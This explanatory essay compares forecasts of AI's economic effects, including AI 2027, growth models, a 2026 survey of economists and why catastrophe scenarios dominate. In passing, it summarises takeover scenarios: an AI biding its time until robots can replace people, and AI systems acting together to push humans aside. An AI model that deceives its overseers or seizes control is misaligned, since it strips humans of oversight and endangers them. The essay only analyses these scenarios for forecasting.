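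The scenario's writers said that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. It was not their central forecast, because their medians, the dates by which they thought its arrival as likely as not, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that surpasses the best human coders was 2030. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything within 2027. The writers thought this could plausibly happen up to five times more slowly or more quickly. They have since revised their dates.

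*AI 2027* requires little economic change before its endings diverge. The stock market rises 30 percent in 2026, junior programmers struggle to find work, and a cheap AI remote worker goes on sale in July 2027. AI also uses 2.5 percent of American power capacity. But the decisive events happen inside one company, with a system that the public has never used. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as building factories. *AI 2027* mainly disputes the bottlenecks to AI progress, arguing that cleverer researchers get more out of the same chips.

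The race ending needs rapid economic change, because the AI waits until there are enough robots to replace people. Regulation and the time needed to build factories could delay that stage by years, but they would do much less to prevent the earlier stage, in which a company hands its research and security to a system it does not understand. Trammell and Korinek also note that an explosion confined to software could happen without showing up in the usual economic indicators. Ordinary GDP growth in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence against the first part of the scenario.

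### Nine objections and the odds

Erdil and Besiroglu listed reasons why AI that can replace human labour might not produce explosive growth, and judged how likely each was to prevent it.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | This would take lasting worldwide coordination against huge incentives |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Unlikely | Energy use and built-up land could each grow at least fiftyfold |
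| Automation is slow | Unlikely | It should take 30 to 40 years at most |
| AI does not reliably do what people want | Unlikely | The problem would have to keep a large share of tasks out of AI's reach |
| Statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Official GDP estimates show no consistent bias |
| Research gets much harder | Very unlikely | A growing AI workforce can raise output without new ideas |
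| People prefer human work | Very unlikely | Output still rises about eightfold if a quarter of tasks stay human |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physics sets limits | Very unlikely | The limits are too far away to matter this century |

Several of the replies depend on how fast the eightfold rise happens. That figure is fairly cautious because it assumes strong bottlenecks between tasks, with σ at one third. The rise would mean growth of just under 30 percent a year if spread over eight years, but 5.3 percent if spread over 40, which is close to the baseline that Moll and Imas suggest.

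The nine objections could also carry weight together even if each is weak. If each independently had a 10 percent chance of blocking explosive growth, the chance that none of them did would be only 39 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are linked, because AI that is very good at solving problems would find ways around many bottlenecks at once. That would make it more likely that all nine fail.

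They estimate that if AI can do nearly all human work, explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not, and they consider any probability below 20 percent unreasonably low. Elsewhere in the paper they give about even odds that such AI arrives *and* explosive growth follows, a stronger claim that they do not defend there. They accept that they are applying growth models well outside the conditions in which the models have been tested. The Foundation for American Innovation has a similar reservation about their review and Davidson's report, and calls both useful thought experiments with limited methods.

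### Fast growth without catastrophe

The growth equations do not imply a disaster, and many people who expect very fast growth do not expect one. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss unreliable AI mainly as something that might hold growth back. Inference Magazine quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, inviting people to imagine decades in which everything from housing to food halves in price every two years. If incomes stayed the same, people could buy 41 percent more each year.

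Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year, according to Moll and Imas. This is at most half the usual threshold for explosive growth, but it would make an economy four to eight times as large in 15 years. He expects biology to speed up even more, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. In January 2026 he published a long essay on AI's imminent risks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei treats catastrophe as a danger people can avert, not as the natural result of fast growth.

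*AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario than *AI 2027*, describes explosive growth that ends well. In it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that neither cheats, which delays superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that even with this slowdown, the scenario has "economic growth roughly doubling every year", presumably meaning that output doubles. Kokotajlo, whose group wrote both scenarios, told Semafor that the group is not against growth, but that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the benefits.

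### How soon the last tasks fall

The same weak-link model can support both the bottleneck view and the explosion view. The last tasks to be automated are the most valuable, because each was holding back everything else. Suppose that σ is 0.5, that AI makes 1 percent of the original tasks free every year, and that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Automation then adds about 2 percent a year to growth in the first decade, 5 percent in the sixth and 15 percent in the ninth. As the automated share rises from 90 to 95 percent, growth reaches 32 percent a year. This is why Erdil and Besiroglu think that even steady automation ends in an explosion, provided it is completed.

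If AI instead takes over a constant share of the tasks that *remain* each year, Trammell and Korinek show that growth is constant. Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation has historically taken over roughly 2 percent of the remaining tasks a year. At that pace, automation contributes about 4 percent a year to growth for as long as the pattern lasts, and some tasks are always left for humans.

Trammell and Korinek doubt that physical work will go unautomated forever. If a machine can do a job, however expensive the machine is, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. But that could take a long time, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that the difficulty of automating physical work is one of the better reasons to doubt explosive growth.

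In this model, automation produces growth of 30 percent a year only if AI takes over about 12 percent of the remaining tasks each year, or 17 percent if σ is 0.3. People who expect explosive growth think automated researchers can speed up automation at least sixfold from its historical pace. Others expect bottlenecks and doubt that automation can speed up that much in work such as nursing or rewiring old buildings, where trials are slow and mistakes hurt people.

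## Why catastrophic scenarios have received more attention

Nobody appears to have counted published AI scenarios by how they end, so the claim that catastrophes get more attention rests on examples. Those from people who work on AI safety lean towards disaster. People in the field have written at least seven well-known accounts of how AI could take control from humans, and others have sorted these by how suddenly AI improves, how many systems take part and what goals those systems have. The moderate scenario has no comparable literature and has had no audience like that of *AI 2027*, whose website received almost a million visitors in its first few weeks.

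Economists and official bodies, by contrast, tend to expect ordinary growth. The International Monetary Fund, for example, expects growth close to its usual rate. But they rarely explain what capable AI would be doing in the meantime. Most academic forecasts of AI's economic effects leave this out by assuming that AI will not improve, as the economist Cunningham (2025) observes in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*. The estimates by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel both extrapolate from what AI could already do.

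Cunningham knew of only two concrete economic forecasts that allow for AI that can do all human work, and neither predicts moderate growth. In one, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, GDP triples in 15 years, which is growth of 7.6 percent a year. In the other, Epoch AI's GATE model, AI automates everything by 2034 and world output is ten times as large by then, which is growth of about 29 percent a year from 2025. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios and the survey by Karger and colleagues have since partly filled this gap, but no one has yet given a full account of strong AI science combined with ordinary growth.

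Many people seem to expect something like that combination. In October 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted rapid progress in AI and fairly flat economic variables. Cunningham warns that these flat forecasts may hide disagreement, because a group divided over whether growth will be explosive can produce a smooth forecast that few of its members believe.

### A small chance of a vast loss

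An unlikely disaster can deserve more study than a likely but mild outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 2 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people and a 60 percent chance of producing the moderate scenario. A research programme that lowers the probability of the catastrophe from 2 to 1.9 percent saves 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million lives in expectation (the probability-weighted average). An equally expensive programme on the moderate scenario helps hospitals adopt new treatments sooner and saves 2 million lives if that scenario comes about, or 0.6 × 2 million = 1.2 million in expectation. The programme on the catastrophe therefore saves almost seven times as many lives in expectation, even though the catastrophe is 30 times less likely than the moderate scenario.

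Which programme is better depends on how much the research achieves. If the first programme lowered the risk by only 0.015 percentage points, the two would be equally good, and nobody can measure a change that small. People who also count future generations would put the loss much higher, so they would consider even tiny reductions worthwhile. But returns to research usually diminish, so we would probably learn less from an eighth takeover scenario than from the first thorough account of a world with brilliant AI scientists and 3 percent growth.

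The calculation is also only about where to spend effort. It is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely, and readers who judge an outcome's probability by the number of scenarios describing it will misjudge it.

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, comes close to saying that a mild future needs no planning. He writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, then he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters one way or the other". That is fair for a plan to control superintelligence, but less fair for decisions about drug approval or retraining, which would affect millions of people in a moderate scenario too. Alexander's mild future is also much milder than the growth-limited scenario, in which AI could transform research without changing GDP growth.

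### Purpose and money

Organisations founded to prevent catastrophes study them. Some writers who accept that things may go well also focus on catastrophes. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* grants that AI may well bring a golden age but considers only bad outcomes. Part of the reason is that comparing bad outcomes shows where measures against one danger can make another worse, which describing a future in which little goes wrong would not show. For example, restricting access to the best models might keep them from terrorists, but it also concentrates power in whoever still has access.

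Projects with a broader purpose also favour scenarios in which things go wrong. The Centre for Future Generations began its scenarios with 25 factors and kept nine, each with two possible outcomes, which gives 512 combinations. It then removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to decisions. It left out the case in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers.

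When choosing its factors, the centre set aside rapid adoption and job losses because it saw them as largely consequences of other factors, such as how capable AI is and how fiercely its developers compete. Economic growth was not among the 25. As a result, no separate combination specified a world with very capable AI and slow adoption. The centre could describe such a world only by adding something to the story, as it did with government restrictions in one ending of "Arms race".

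Britain's Government Office for Science describes its five futures as "plausible and stretching", and a future close to the official growth forecast would not be much of a stretch. The office also assumed no policy response from the British government, so that officials could use the scenarios to test possible responses. The set still includes a quiet future, Slow Burn.

Funding is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for a lot of work on AI risk, but it has also sought challenges to its own views. In 2023 it ran a contest for arguments that might change its mind about when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and received 135 entries. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* also reports a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research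 Institute, awarded as part of the same interest in challenges. The institute later produced the main survey of economists, which is among the best evidence on how many experts expect ordinary growth.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has also paid for hopeful visions of the future. *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* announced a contest for plausible and aspirational worlds with artificial general intelligence, and *Worldbuilding competition* reports that 144 teams from 44 countries took part. In 2024 the institute offered $70,000 for creative work on the risks of superintelligence and received more than 180 entries, according to *Superintelligence Imagined*. The hopeful contest offered more prize money, but its rules said that entries need not describe the most probable future, and the other contest was about danger,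 so neither gave entrants much reason to describe a future just because it was likely.

### Stories need events

Detailed stories about AI are rare even when they end in disaster. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was once asked why so few people had described concretely how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, and he offered several guesses:

- Any concrete story is almost certainly wrong, so people doubt that it is useful and retreat to vaguer ones.
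- Someone with the right background will spot the mistakes, which is demoralising and may discredit the writer's general view.
- It is unclear what anyone would do with the finished story.
- The work is hard and takes a long time.
- Many people who think about the future expect AI to improve so fast that there is not much to describe.

The first four apply at least as strongly to the moderate scenario, which needs detail about laboratories, firms and regulators over decades. The last should favour it, because slow change leaves much to describe.

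Slow change lacks a plot that a reader can follow and remember. The outcome of *AI 2027* depends on one committee's decision about one AI system, but nothing similar happens when thousands of hospitals take 15 years to adopt a better diagnostic tool. Ease of writing can also determine which scenarios get written. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story of human extinction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they explain on its website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, that they chose the setting because it was "plausible and easy to write". They set the story's start in the near future because a later date would have required more invented technology, though they were unsure that events would move so quickly.

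A vivid story can also seem more likely than it is. People commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though its scenario could not happen without a break in relations. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

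The fallacy makes any scenario seem more likely when it is described in detail, and so far people have mostly described disasters this way. A detailed moderate scenario would benefit too. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that every detail is a chance to be wrong, but they argue that almost all paths lead to the same end, so the end can be predictable even when the path is not. This is a good answer if almost all paths do lead there, but one story cannot support that claim, and they say that ten or a hundred would be more convincing.

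Choosing the most likely event at every step creates a different bias. Soon after *AI 2027* appeared, a reader named Yitzi wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. The *AI 2027* team replied that such shocks partly explained why its median dates were later than the story's. If a crash, a war and serious unrest each have a 30 percent chance, a writer who always picks the more likely option will include none of them. But if the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent.

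A story built this way will have fewer interruptions than the real future probably will. This matters because the moderate scenario consists largely of delays. Any particular slow regulator, failed project or shortage of electricians may be too unlikely to include, even when some combination of them is almost certain. Yitzi's version probably has too many interruptions, since with the same numbers, all three shocks happen together only 2.7 percent of the time.

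Some disasters also lack a dramatic story. Windows on Theory guesses that if AI turns out badly, the most likely form is a "hot mess", in which many problems add up and no single event is to blame. If so, the focus on dramatic stories neglects an important kind of bad outcome as well as moderate outcomes.

### Writing a good ending, and the call for alternatives

The catastrophic ending of *AI 2027* was written first, and *AI 2027* says it was not aimed at any particular outcome. The more hopeful ending came afterwards and went through several iterations. The AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* explains that this ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a rather difficult situation. This is evidence only that it is hard to rescue a world already close to disaster, and a moderate scenario can start from a world that never gets there.

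The AI Futures Project later spent most of its time for a year on *AI 2040*, its attempt to describe a good future. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Alexander explains that the United States makes only good choices in it, while other countries behave as they naturally would. It is also far from moderate because it includes explosive growth.

The writer of a hopeful story has to show that its remedy works, which can expose weaknesses that an abstract argument hides. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which they improve the world. The same test would be useful for the moderate scenario. The writer would have to explain what AI discovers in, say, 2031, why the discovery takes years to reach a factory, and why better AI does not shorten that wait.

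The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, invited people to write alternatives. It offered $2,500 for a high-quality scenario, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed *AI 2027*, and $100 for finding an error. It named three existing stories as good enough to qualify, including *AI and Leviathan* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*.

The AI Futures Project's call for alternative scenarios produced at least two serious responses, but neither combines strong AI science with ordinary economic growth. Yitzi's story was an early response, which the team called optimistic only for people who do not want artificial general intelligence soon. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) came later and describes AI that stops short of superintelligence, but its economy grows too fast to be moderate. The project does not appear to have announced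 any winners. The limited response is weak evidence about how plausible the missing combination is, because the $2,500 prize was small for work that took the team itself many months.

### Reputation

Hopeful visions of AI can sound odd, or like marketing, especially when they come from companies that sell it. In an essay on AI's possible benefits, the bloggers Rudolf and Florence argue that such visions have shrunk as the technology has come closer. They say that people who expect extinction focus on avoiding it, people in policy keep quiet about benefits that sound like science fiction, and technical progress has drawn attention to practical machine learning.

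Writers also expect hopeful scenarios to be labeled as such. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms welcomed "exercises in hope" as long as their writers flag them. That is reasonable, since hoping for an outcome is different from predicting it. But catastrophic scenarios can also be exercises, and their writers should say so when they are.

Embarrassment explains the shortage of utopian scenarios better than the shortage of moderate ones. Economists can respectably predict ordinary growth, and a forecast of 2.4 percent growth does not sound like a sales pitch. AI companies have even supported some of the closest examples of moderate scenarios. Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch AI's projection to 2030, and Korinek and colleagues work with Anthropic's research institute. Warnings also attract suspicion, and the *AI 2027* team felt it necessary to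 deny that its forecast of superintelligence was hype.

The Foresight Institute says the discussion centres on a few prominent paths, often with artificial general intelligence, short timelines or centralised control. It chose its two pathways because people often mentioned them but rarely worked them out in detail. One is the Tool AI pathway described earlier, and the other is a future of decentralised technology with an emphasis on defence. To encourage criticism, it offered $5,000 for the best comments on its forecasting questions, twice what the AI Futures Project offered for a complete scenario.

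### Belief

People who write scenarios may think the moderate one is unlikely. This is probably the main reason AI safety researchers write more about catastrophe, and it does not imply bias. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research within a few years has little reason to spend a year describing a world where that never matters. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues considered at least a medium future "nearly certain" within five to ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares find that optimistic stories usually depend on AI that is unrealistically easy to align with human goals or unrealistically powerless. One critic of the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest argued that the least realistic future is one that looks normal.

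The *AI 2027* team backed its beliefs with small bets. It stands to win $100 if AI reaches its "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, and to pay $100 otherwise. Most of the bets sceptics offered were about whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. Both sides were sincere, but they disagreed about AI's capabilities, so settling all of those bets would leave the growth-limited scenario largely untested.

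Some people do expect ordinary growth but have not described it, and belief cannot explain why. Moll and Imas accept that capabilities are exploding, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep rising, yet neither pair has written a year-by-year account. Division of labour is a likely reason. The people who follow AI most closely write about laboratories and models, while economists write about output and wages and can publish a growth rate without imagining specific discoveries. A year-by-year scenario needs both kinds of knowledge, and few groups have had a reason to combine them.

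What people expect also depends partly on what they have read. If vivid stories make explosive growth easier to imagine, more people will come to expect it and write about it. Economists, whose models mostly start from ordinary growth, could come to expect ordinary growth in the same way. Nobody has measured how scenarios change readers' expectations, so the size of either effect is unknown.

### What the imbalance costs

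A government that prepares only for explosive growth may choose badly if growth is more moderate. Strict limits on access to the best models might be justified if those models could soon escape control or help someone build a weapon. If growth is moderate, the same limits could slow medical research for decades. The government would also have neglected less dramatic problems, such as training enough laboratory staff to test AI-generated proposals. And if forecasters repeatedly warn of explosive growth that does not arrive, people may stop listening before a real danger appears.

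Stories about AI catastrophe could help bring about what they describe. Rudolf and Florence note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky's warnings with getting him interested in AI. They add that AI systems learn from what people write about AI, so a large body of stories about treacherous machines might influence how real ones behave. The first concern rests on one person's account and the second on a plausible mechanism, and neither would justify hiding a real risk.

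Too much attention to moderate futures would also cause problems. If an official forecast leaves out capable AI, its readers get no warning of what would make it wrong. A finance ministry could see GDP grow at 2 percent for years while AI took over most of the research inside a few companies. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a slow path of this kind, in which AI spreads gradually through the economy, people patch its faults, and life is mostly fine until AI systems acting together are able to push humans aside. This path might be identical to a moderate scenario for its first decade.

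*Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, recommends testing each strategy against several plausible futures, because neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods have produced reliable predictions. The method works only if someone has described each of these futures well enough to use. Cunningham compares the present to early 2020, when governments deciding on lockdowns needed a clear idea of what would happen without them.

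As a remedy, he and a colleague suggested paying a couple of dozen economics graduate students to write very explicit five-page forecasts, with prizes for the most compelling. At $2,500 each, the sum the AI Futures Project offered for an alternative scenario, 24 forecasts would cost only $60,000.

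## Whether forecasters disagree about AI or about economics

Two people can make the same growth forecast while disagreeing about both how likely advanced AI is and how much it would raise growth. Suppose forecaster A gives advanced AI a 20 percent chance and expects growth of 10 percent a year with it and 2 percent without it. A's overall forecast is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 percent. Forecaster B gives advanced AI an 80 percent chance but expects growth of only 4 percent with it and 2 percent without it, which also gives 3.6 percent. Forecaster C combines B's 80 percent chance with A's growth rates and gets 8.4 percent. C disagrees with A only about AI, specifically how likely it is, and with B only about economics, specifically how fast the economy would grow with it.

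Conditional forecasts separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about economics. If forecasters all assume that the same AI has arrived, any remaining differences in their growth forecasts come from disagreement about the economy. A scenario provides that shared assumption even if nobody expects it to happen.

### The 2026 survey

Karger and colleagues used this method on a large scale between October 2025 and February 2026. They analysed answers from 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and most of them finished in the top 2 percent of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The survey took eight hours on average.

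Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The economists who did were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for experience and region, but the results changed little. They also invited Nobel laureates and other famous economists, but only two of them are in the final sample. The results therefore mostly show what specialists in AI, growth and technology think.

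Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030, then forecast the economy under each. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person at it.

| | Slow | The survey's moderate scenario | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories, with human assistants, quickly improve solar cells or fusion components | Years of research take days, weeks or months and produce game-changing technologies |
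| Freelance programming | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | Almost all jobs that take up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Economists' growth forecast, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Economists' growth forecast, 2045–49 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

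*Growth is the median forecast of annual US GDP growth.*

The economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61 percent chance. The AI experts, Karger and colleagues' term for the industry and policy groups combined, gave it 62 percent, the public 59 percent and the superforecasters 55 percent. Yet the economists' overall forecast was for growth of 2.5 percent a year in both periods, barely above the previous five years' average of 2.4 percent.

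Weighting the table's three growth forecasts for 2025–29 by their probabilities gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.5 percent. Even an economist who was certain of rapid progress would have forecast only about 3.3 percent. The economists forecast low growth mainly because they think advanced AI would add little to it, and much less because they doubt advanced AI will arrive.

The other groups expected somewhat more from rapid progress, especially in the long run:

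| Overall forecast / forecast with rapid progress | GDP growth, 2025–29 | GDP growth, 2045–49 | TFP growth, 2025–29 | TFP growth, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 / 3.3% | 2.5 / 3.5% | 1.2 / 2.0% | 1.5 / 2.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5 / 3.7% | 3.0 / 5.3% | 1.2 / 1.9% | 1.7 / 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 / 3.7% | 2.5 / 4.0% | 1.0 / 2.0% | 1.0 / 2.2% |
| Public | 2.4 / 3.5% | 2.8 / 4.5% | 1.0 / 2.0% | 1.3 / 2.5% |

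These medians are all far below 30 percent, but they are not trivial. If growth changed steadily between the two periods, rapid progress would make the American economy of 2050 about 25 percent larger than the economists' overall forecast implies. According to Karger and colleagues, the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5 percent a year in 1992–2001. The economists also expected rapid progress to reduce the share of adults who work or look for work from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. Comparing the rapid and slow scenarios, Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs to AI.

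Official forecasters expect less growth than the economists do. Karger and colleagues collected nine other forecasts for 2025–29, from sources such as the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the International Monetary Fund and Goldman Sachs. Eight are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the exception is the White House budget office's, at 2.8 percent. The only two official forecasts in the comparison for the late 2040s are 1.3 and 1.6 percent, about a percentage point below the economists' figure. The CBO also expects TFP to grow by 0.8 percent a year in 2025–29 and 1.1 percent in the late 2040s, while the economists expect 1.2 and 1.5 percent. A forecast of 2.5 percent growth can therefore still include an effect from AI.

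### The economists' reasons

In their written explanations, the economists most often said that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to how long electricity, cars and personal computers took to spread. Many also expected shortages of power, chips and data centres to limit firms' use of AI, however good it became.

Others expected AI to have a large effect but thought an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change would offset much of it. One economist expected AI to add about two percentage points to growth by 2030 but thought demographic decline, climate damage and political instability would offset part of the gain. Growth of 2.5 percent can therefore include a sizeable contribution from AI, because growth without AI might have been lower than it is today.

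The people with the highest forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these problems. Several economists with ordinary forecasts also saw promise in research but did not expect it to matter much by 2030.

Some low growth forecasts represent disaster, because Karger and colleagues told respondents to enter −100 percent if human economic activity ceased. One economist entered −100 percent for the 10th percentile of growth in 2050, meaning at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and put the best case at about 20 percent growth. Because the forecasts include catastrophic futures, a median of 2.5 percent does not show how likely the respondents think the moderate scenario is.

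### Splitting up the disagreement

To find out whether the economists disagreed mainly about AI or about its effects, Karger and colleagues divided the *variance* of their forecasts into parts. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, as the average squared distance from their mean. The calculation had three steps:

1. Most economists had given a low, a middle and a high forecast of growth, both overall and for rapid progress. Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each set of three numbers. They had no such ranges for the slow and moderate scenarios, so they combined the two and inferred their joint spread from the other answers.
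2. They then merged the curves into one large distribution. In effect, they drew a scenario at random according to its probability, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's curve.
3. Finally, they calculated how much of the total variance came from differences between scenarios and how much from differences within them. They split each part again into individual economists' uncertainty and disagreement between economists.

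| Source of the variance in GDP forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Among economists, disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for about 50 times as much variance as disagreement about which scenario will happen. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about AI's effects. The pattern is the same among AI experts, where disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 31 percent of the variance for 2045–49 and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.4 percent. But in both groups, the largest source of variance is each respondent's own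 uncertainty about what will happen.

The 0.3 percent needs careful interpretation. It does not show that the economists agreed about AI. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, while another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. The paper's equations imply that

variance from disagreement about AI = (gap in average growth between scenarios)² × (variance of the probabilities)

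The published results imply that the economists expect growth to be about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than in the other two scenarios, and that the probabilities they assign to rapid progress have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Disagreement about AI therefore contributes about 1² × 0.08² ≈ 0.006 to the total variance of 2.2, or 0.3 percent. If the economists had expected a gap of ten points, the same disagreement about AI would have contributed 100 times as much, nearly twice the contribution of their present disagreement about growth within a scenario.

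Disagreement about AI barely affects these forecasts because the economists agree that AI makes little difference to growth. The same method can produce the opposite result. In an example from Karger and colleagues, two imaginary forecasters expect growth of 8 and 6 percent with rapid progress and about 2 percent otherwise, and differences between the scenarios account for 89 percent of the variance.

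Karger and colleagues merge the slow and moderate scenarios, so any dispute over which of the two will happen counts as disagreement within a scenario. This makes disagreement about AI look smaller than it is. The effect is probably small, because the economists' growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points in 2025–29. A rough calculation puts it at about 1 percent of the variance, still far below 16 percent.

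The second problem, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge, is that each scenario covers everything from research to robotics, so two people who both assume rapid progress may have different machines in mind. The written explanations suggest that forecasters who departed from the scenario descriptions usually imagined better AI for mental work and slower progress in robotics. The growth models depend heavily on whether physical work remains a weak link, so even that difference could matter a good deal by 2050.

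### Cunningham's compendium

Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025. Karger and colleagues quote him: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He meant that forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and much less over its current impact, how quickly it spreads or how easily it can replace human services.

Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035, more than a decade of current world output.

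Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of the list and Epoch AI's GATE model is at the top. Between them are forecasts by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, by Goldman Sachs, and by several teams of academic economists. Sorting them by growth nearly sorts them by how much AI can do:

| Forecast | Points added to annual growth | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|
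| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | Eventually automates 23% of the tasks it could affect |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | Does office tasks of moderate difficulty, with no robots |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | Makes mental work 30% more productive and speeds up innovation |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Automates all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE | 30 | Automates most tasks within two decades |

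Anton Korinek's work is the best evidence for Cunningham's view. He helped to produce both the estimate of 2.8 points and the estimate of 18, as well as the Anthropic Institute scenarios, in which growth in the final year ranges from 2.4 to 15.4 percent. Much of the difference comes from what he and his colleagues assumed AI would do. A single economist's work therefore covers most of the range. (The 18 points do not match the tripling of GDP in 15 years that Cunningham had reported a month earlier.)

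The low estimates are also less independent than they look, because several institutions with similar results are repeating a few early judgments about how much work AI can profitably do. An International Monetary Fund estimate of 0.2 points for Europe uses Acemoglu's method and almost exactly his inputs. A study published by the European Central Bank uses the same method, and Penn Wharton uses the same 23 percent. Among the higher estimates, the Bank for International Settlements based its productivity assumption partly on Goldman Sachs's number.

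These estimates also don't always show what their authors believe. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the GATE paper, has said he does not expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years, although the model can produce that result. Acemoglu's calculation does not show what he would expect if AI could do all human work. To learn whether he and Erdil disagree about economics, someone would have to ask them both about AI with the same capabilities, as Karger and colleagues did with their respondents.

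### How both could be right

Differences in AI explain much of the range in the forecasts Cunningham compared, because those forecasts assume very different AI. They explain almost none of the range among the people Karger and colleagues compared, who mostly expect AI to make little difference to growth. Both results are plausible for the groups compared, but it is harder to say what separates a typical economist from someone who expects explosive growth.

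The forecasts of one superforecaster in the survey, Bayesian Investor, help to answer this question. His *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) gives his answers to the same questions in a related survey that February. He put the chance of slow progress at 3 percent, moderate at 48 percent and rapid at 49 percent. His median forecast for American economic growth from 2030 to 2050 was 32 percent a year, with a low estimate of 11 percent and a high estimate of 85 percent.

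If the economists adopted his probabilities but kept their own growth forecasts for each scenario, their overall forecast for 2045–49 would be 0.03 × 2.0 + 0.48 × 2.8 + 0.49 × 3.5 = 3.1 percent, compared with 2.6 percent using their own probabilities. Agreement about AI in 2030 would therefore narrow the gap of nearly 30 percentage points by only half a point.

The scenarios stop at the end of 2030, so this is weaker support for Karger and colleagues than it seems. Bayesian Investor expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid. An economist who expects AI to level off after 2030 would disagree with him about AI, but the calculation would count this as disagreement about growth within a scenario. In forecasts for the 2040s, disagreement attributed to economics could therefore include disagreement about up to twenty years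 of AI progress.

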